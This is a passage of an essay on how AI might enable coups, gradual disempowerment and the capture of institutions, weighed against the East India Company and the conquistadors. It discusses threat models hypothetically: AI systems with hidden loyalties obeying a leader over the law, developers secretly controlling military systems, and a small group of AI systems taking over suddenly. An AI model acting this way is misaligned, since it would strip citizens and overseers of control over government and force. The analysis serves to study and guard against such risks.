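Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed one leader, that leader would need far fewer supporters. The paper is mainly about coups, but the argument also applies to democratic backsliding, because surveillance, censorship and the harassment of opponents currently require willing staff.

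In the earlier example based on Svolik's model, a dictator whose allies had a 30 per cent chance of defeating each of his four power grabs had a 24 per cent chance of succeeding in all four. If he replaced enough of them with obedient machines to cut their chance to 10 per cent, his own would rise to 66 per cent. Tom Moyane needed consultants, a restructuring and a long campaign against senior managers to weaken South Africa's revenue service. A leader with an automated tax office would need to remove fewer people and would leave fewer witnesses.

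This is still a projection. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the main risks it described required AI far more capable than what existed then. Models have improved greatly since, but the risk also depends on governments and armies handing the relevant work to AI systems, and on those systems obeying a person instead of the law.

Officials had taken more limited steps by late 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement under which AI developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process. According to Stanger, officials showed the detailed rules to a handful of companies in August and will not publish them. Early access can help a government find dangerous flaws before a model's release, and secrecy doesn't prove that anyone has misused the access. But outsiders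 cannot check whether officials favour particular firms or use the models for partisan purposes, so any capture would be harder to detect.

Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, require the systems to follow the law, and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. A leader might later remove these safeguards, but Forethought argues that powerful people have good reason to agree to them now, while none can be sure who would benefit from a coup.

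### States that no longer need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people for two reasons. People can steer them directly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also cannot function without people's labour, taxes and military service, so rulers who neglect the population damage their own power. AI could end this dependence, which would also weaken people's ability to steer institutions directly.

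Suppose 80 of every 100 units of a government's revenue come from people's work. The rulers are considering a repressive law worth 10 units to them, but people would respond by withholding a quarter of their work. That would cost the rulers 20 units, so they don't pass the law. If AI systems later produce 80 of the 100 units and people only 20, the same protest would cost the rulers 5 units, and the law would become worthwhile for them.

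Competition could drive the change without anyone planning it. Firms that insist on human staff lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies could use their growing wealth to push policy and public opinion towards more automation. On this account, the AI systems are captors only in a loose sense, because none of them has to seek power.

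As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it stayed one. Pensioners do little paid work in any rich democracy, yet governments court them because they vote. Elections can evidently protect people who have little economic leverage, at least while most of the officials who run the elections, and most of the soldiers who might be told to ignore the result, are people too. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that elections have always depended on people in this way, so it is hard to know how well they would protect anyone otherwise.

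Their own figures do not yet show a loss of leverage. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. These figures predate the most capable AI systems. A steep and lasting fall in labour's share would be an early warning of such a loss, though it could have other causes. So far, automated systems have taken over choices about what to recommend, trade or ship, but the loss of political influence remains a projection.

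*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats handing decisions to AI as permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. A tax office that lets an AI system assess returns can take the work back as long as it still employs experienced assessors and has the legal authority to overrule the system. If it dismisses the assessors, it may keep that authority but lack the expertise to use it.

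### How well the comparison with the Company fits

The Company's directors were months away from Bengal by sea, so they could seldom stop their employees in time. The largest American AI companies are within easy reach of American courts and officials, so their home state can supervise them much more easily. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how Meta's policy operation in Delhi grew within five years from one official with an assistant in a shared workspace to a team with its own large office. India can regulate Meta's business there but has no authority over its headquarters, and the American government may take Meta's side, as ministers in London took the Company's when they sent it warships in 1747. The comparison therefore fits countries that import AI better than it fits the United States.

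No AI company has an army, whereas the Company had more than 200,000 soldiers, as the historian William Dalrymple pointed out in an August 2026 New York Times essay reported by Common Dreams. He also noted that in 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit, which he thinks puts them ahead of the Company's men in one respect. But a commission places an executive under the army's command and gives the company no soldiers of its own. A company that lost a dispute with its government today could sue, lobby or leave, but it could not go to war as the Company did at Plassey. Forethought fears that AI developers might one day secretly control military systems that the state believes are its own, but this too is a projection.

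AI companies could gain influence much faster than the Company, which took 165 years to get from its charter to the revenue of Bengal. Courts and elections have not sped up to match. If elections are held every four years, a captor that takes one step every two years can take two steps between elections, and one that takes a step every month can take 48. Speed also has a disadvantage for the captor, because people notice rapid change. Within 15 months of Leading the Future's launch, its opponents were winning votes by attacking data centres. Stanger's 2025 essay is right that the Company's slow pace made the whole sequence harder to see, but it exaggerates in claiming that few contemporaries noticed the Company's rise. Bengal's governor objected to the grant of 1717 at once.

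A more basic difference is that AI systems are easy to copy. The Company had to recruit and pay every official, and many of them enriched themselves at its expense. A developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, without giving the copies a share of the profits. A captor could therefore expand without creating ambitious subordinates like those who often disobeyed the Company's directors. Copying also spreads mistakes. If a government uses the same model in its courts, police and tax office, one hidden flaw could affect all three.

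Copying also helps rivals. Several firms can offer similar models at the same time, whereas no one else could tax a district once the Company had taken it. Stanger mentions a chip, announced in May 2026, that can run a model approaching frontier capability on a home computer. Such machines weaken any single company's control over AI, unless the maker keeps control of the software's permissions. Advanced chips and large data centres are scarcer, and they are more like Bengal's land because two firms cannot use the same one at once.

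The East India Company depended on human staff, and its rule ended after its own Indian soldiers rebelled. AI companies still need engineers who can resign or talk to reporters, and POGO lists company insiders among the industry's recent critics. Resignations will matter less as AI systems become able to do more of the engineers' work. If the same happens in armies and civil services, it will remove a check that operated in every historical case. This is the most serious reason to doubt that the past is a good guide.

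Finally, the Company's charter lapsed unless Parliament renewed it, so Parliament could impose conditions for renewing it. An AI company needs no charter, so it loses nothing if legislators fail to act. Governments can still regulate it, stop buying from it or break it up, but they have to overcome its resistance each time. Stanger proposes community AI systems, run by public libraries, whose charters would expire after a fixed term unless a local board renewed them. The same principle could apply to government contracts with AI suppliers, if the agency kept enough staff to let a contract lapse.

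Supervision a company sets up for itself is a poor substitute for outside supervision. Facebook created an Oversight Board to rule on difficult content decisions, and the board's funding eventually exceeded $200 million. Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board.

### Would bankruptcy, rebellion or a stronger state still end it?

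The Company's request for a loan in 1772 gave Parliament leverage it had lacked five years earlier. AI developers could end up in a similar position. According to Stanger, one of them has committed to buy $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider. A developer that could not pay might have to accept whatever conditions came with a rescue.

The government might also demand little in return for the rescue, because it could not risk letting the company fail. Teachout (2025), in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, warns that the collapse of one of the three biggest technology firms could cause mayhem across society. Even a complete bankruptcy would leave the models and data centres for someone else to buy. It would also do nothing to restrain officials who had captured the state, and would do little about automation spread across thousands of firms.

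Whether a rebellion succeeds depends on how much rulers need the people who rebel. In late 2026 rulers still needed people a great deal, since humans staffed the armies, ran the ministries and did most of the paid work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and security forces could eventually stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Even without such automation, it is risky to rely on rebellion as a check, because the Indian rebels of 1857 brought down the East India Company and were then ruled by the British Crown.

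A stronger home state did the most to end the trading companies' rule, and it is still the most likely check on AI companies. Dalrymple concludes from the East India Company's fate that "states can master corporations", though he thinks today's governments lack the courage to do so. He notes that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament once owned shares in the Company, but Parliament still ended its rule.

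However, a state that takes over an AI company acquires its models, just as Britain acquired the Company's army and territories. Nationalisation would then remove the company as a captor but give officials the means to capture institutions themselves. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. If a state had become strong mainly by automating its own work, its strength would not protect against the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Any plan to restrain AI companies therefore has to specify who would control the systems afterwards and who could remove those people from control.

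### Sudden conquest and slow institutions

Some critics expect AI to bring a sudden takeover, which would make the slow history of the Company a poor model. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo looks to three conquerors instead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo infers that a small group of AI systems with only moderately better technology and strategy might defeat much larger forces.

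He anticipates the charge that he picked cases to suit his argument. He replies that three such conquerors from the same small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This reasonably answers the suggestion that the men were merely lucky, but it does not establish how often such expeditions succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier failed to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to capture Aden in 1513.

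A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that smallpox and other diseases explain the conquests in the Americas better than technology or strategy. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. The Portuguese case supports him, since plague played no part in it.

The objection that the example is cherry-picked applies equally to the East India Company, since very few chartered companies came to rule large populations. The Company and the conquistadors show that a small party can sometimes gain control of a much larger one, slowly or quickly, but they cannot show how likely an AI takeover is.

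Sudden takeovers also relied on divided opponents. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies with their own grievances against the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies, much as the Company turned on the Marathas after they had helped it against Mysore. A sudden takeover can also depend on earlier, gradual gains. The Company conquered Bengal in eight years, but from forts and towns it had acquired over more than a century. An AI system with no access to weapons, money or infrastructure would find a sudden takeover much harder, so limiting what institutions hand over helps against both sudden takeover and gradual capture.

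Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the effects of AI will arrive so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that even a transformative technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it.

Government may adapt to AI especially slowly because much of its work is hard to check. No test can confirm that a judge chose the right sentence or that a diplomat made the right concession. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, leaders will need human officials, and states will need people's work, for longer than the more alarming projections suggest. That would leave more time to strengthen courts, regulators and other institutions.

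Slow change does not prevent gradual capture, as the Company's long rise shows. A government that takes fifteen years to automate its tax office will lose its experienced assessors as surely as one that takes two, unless it keeps hiring and training new ones.
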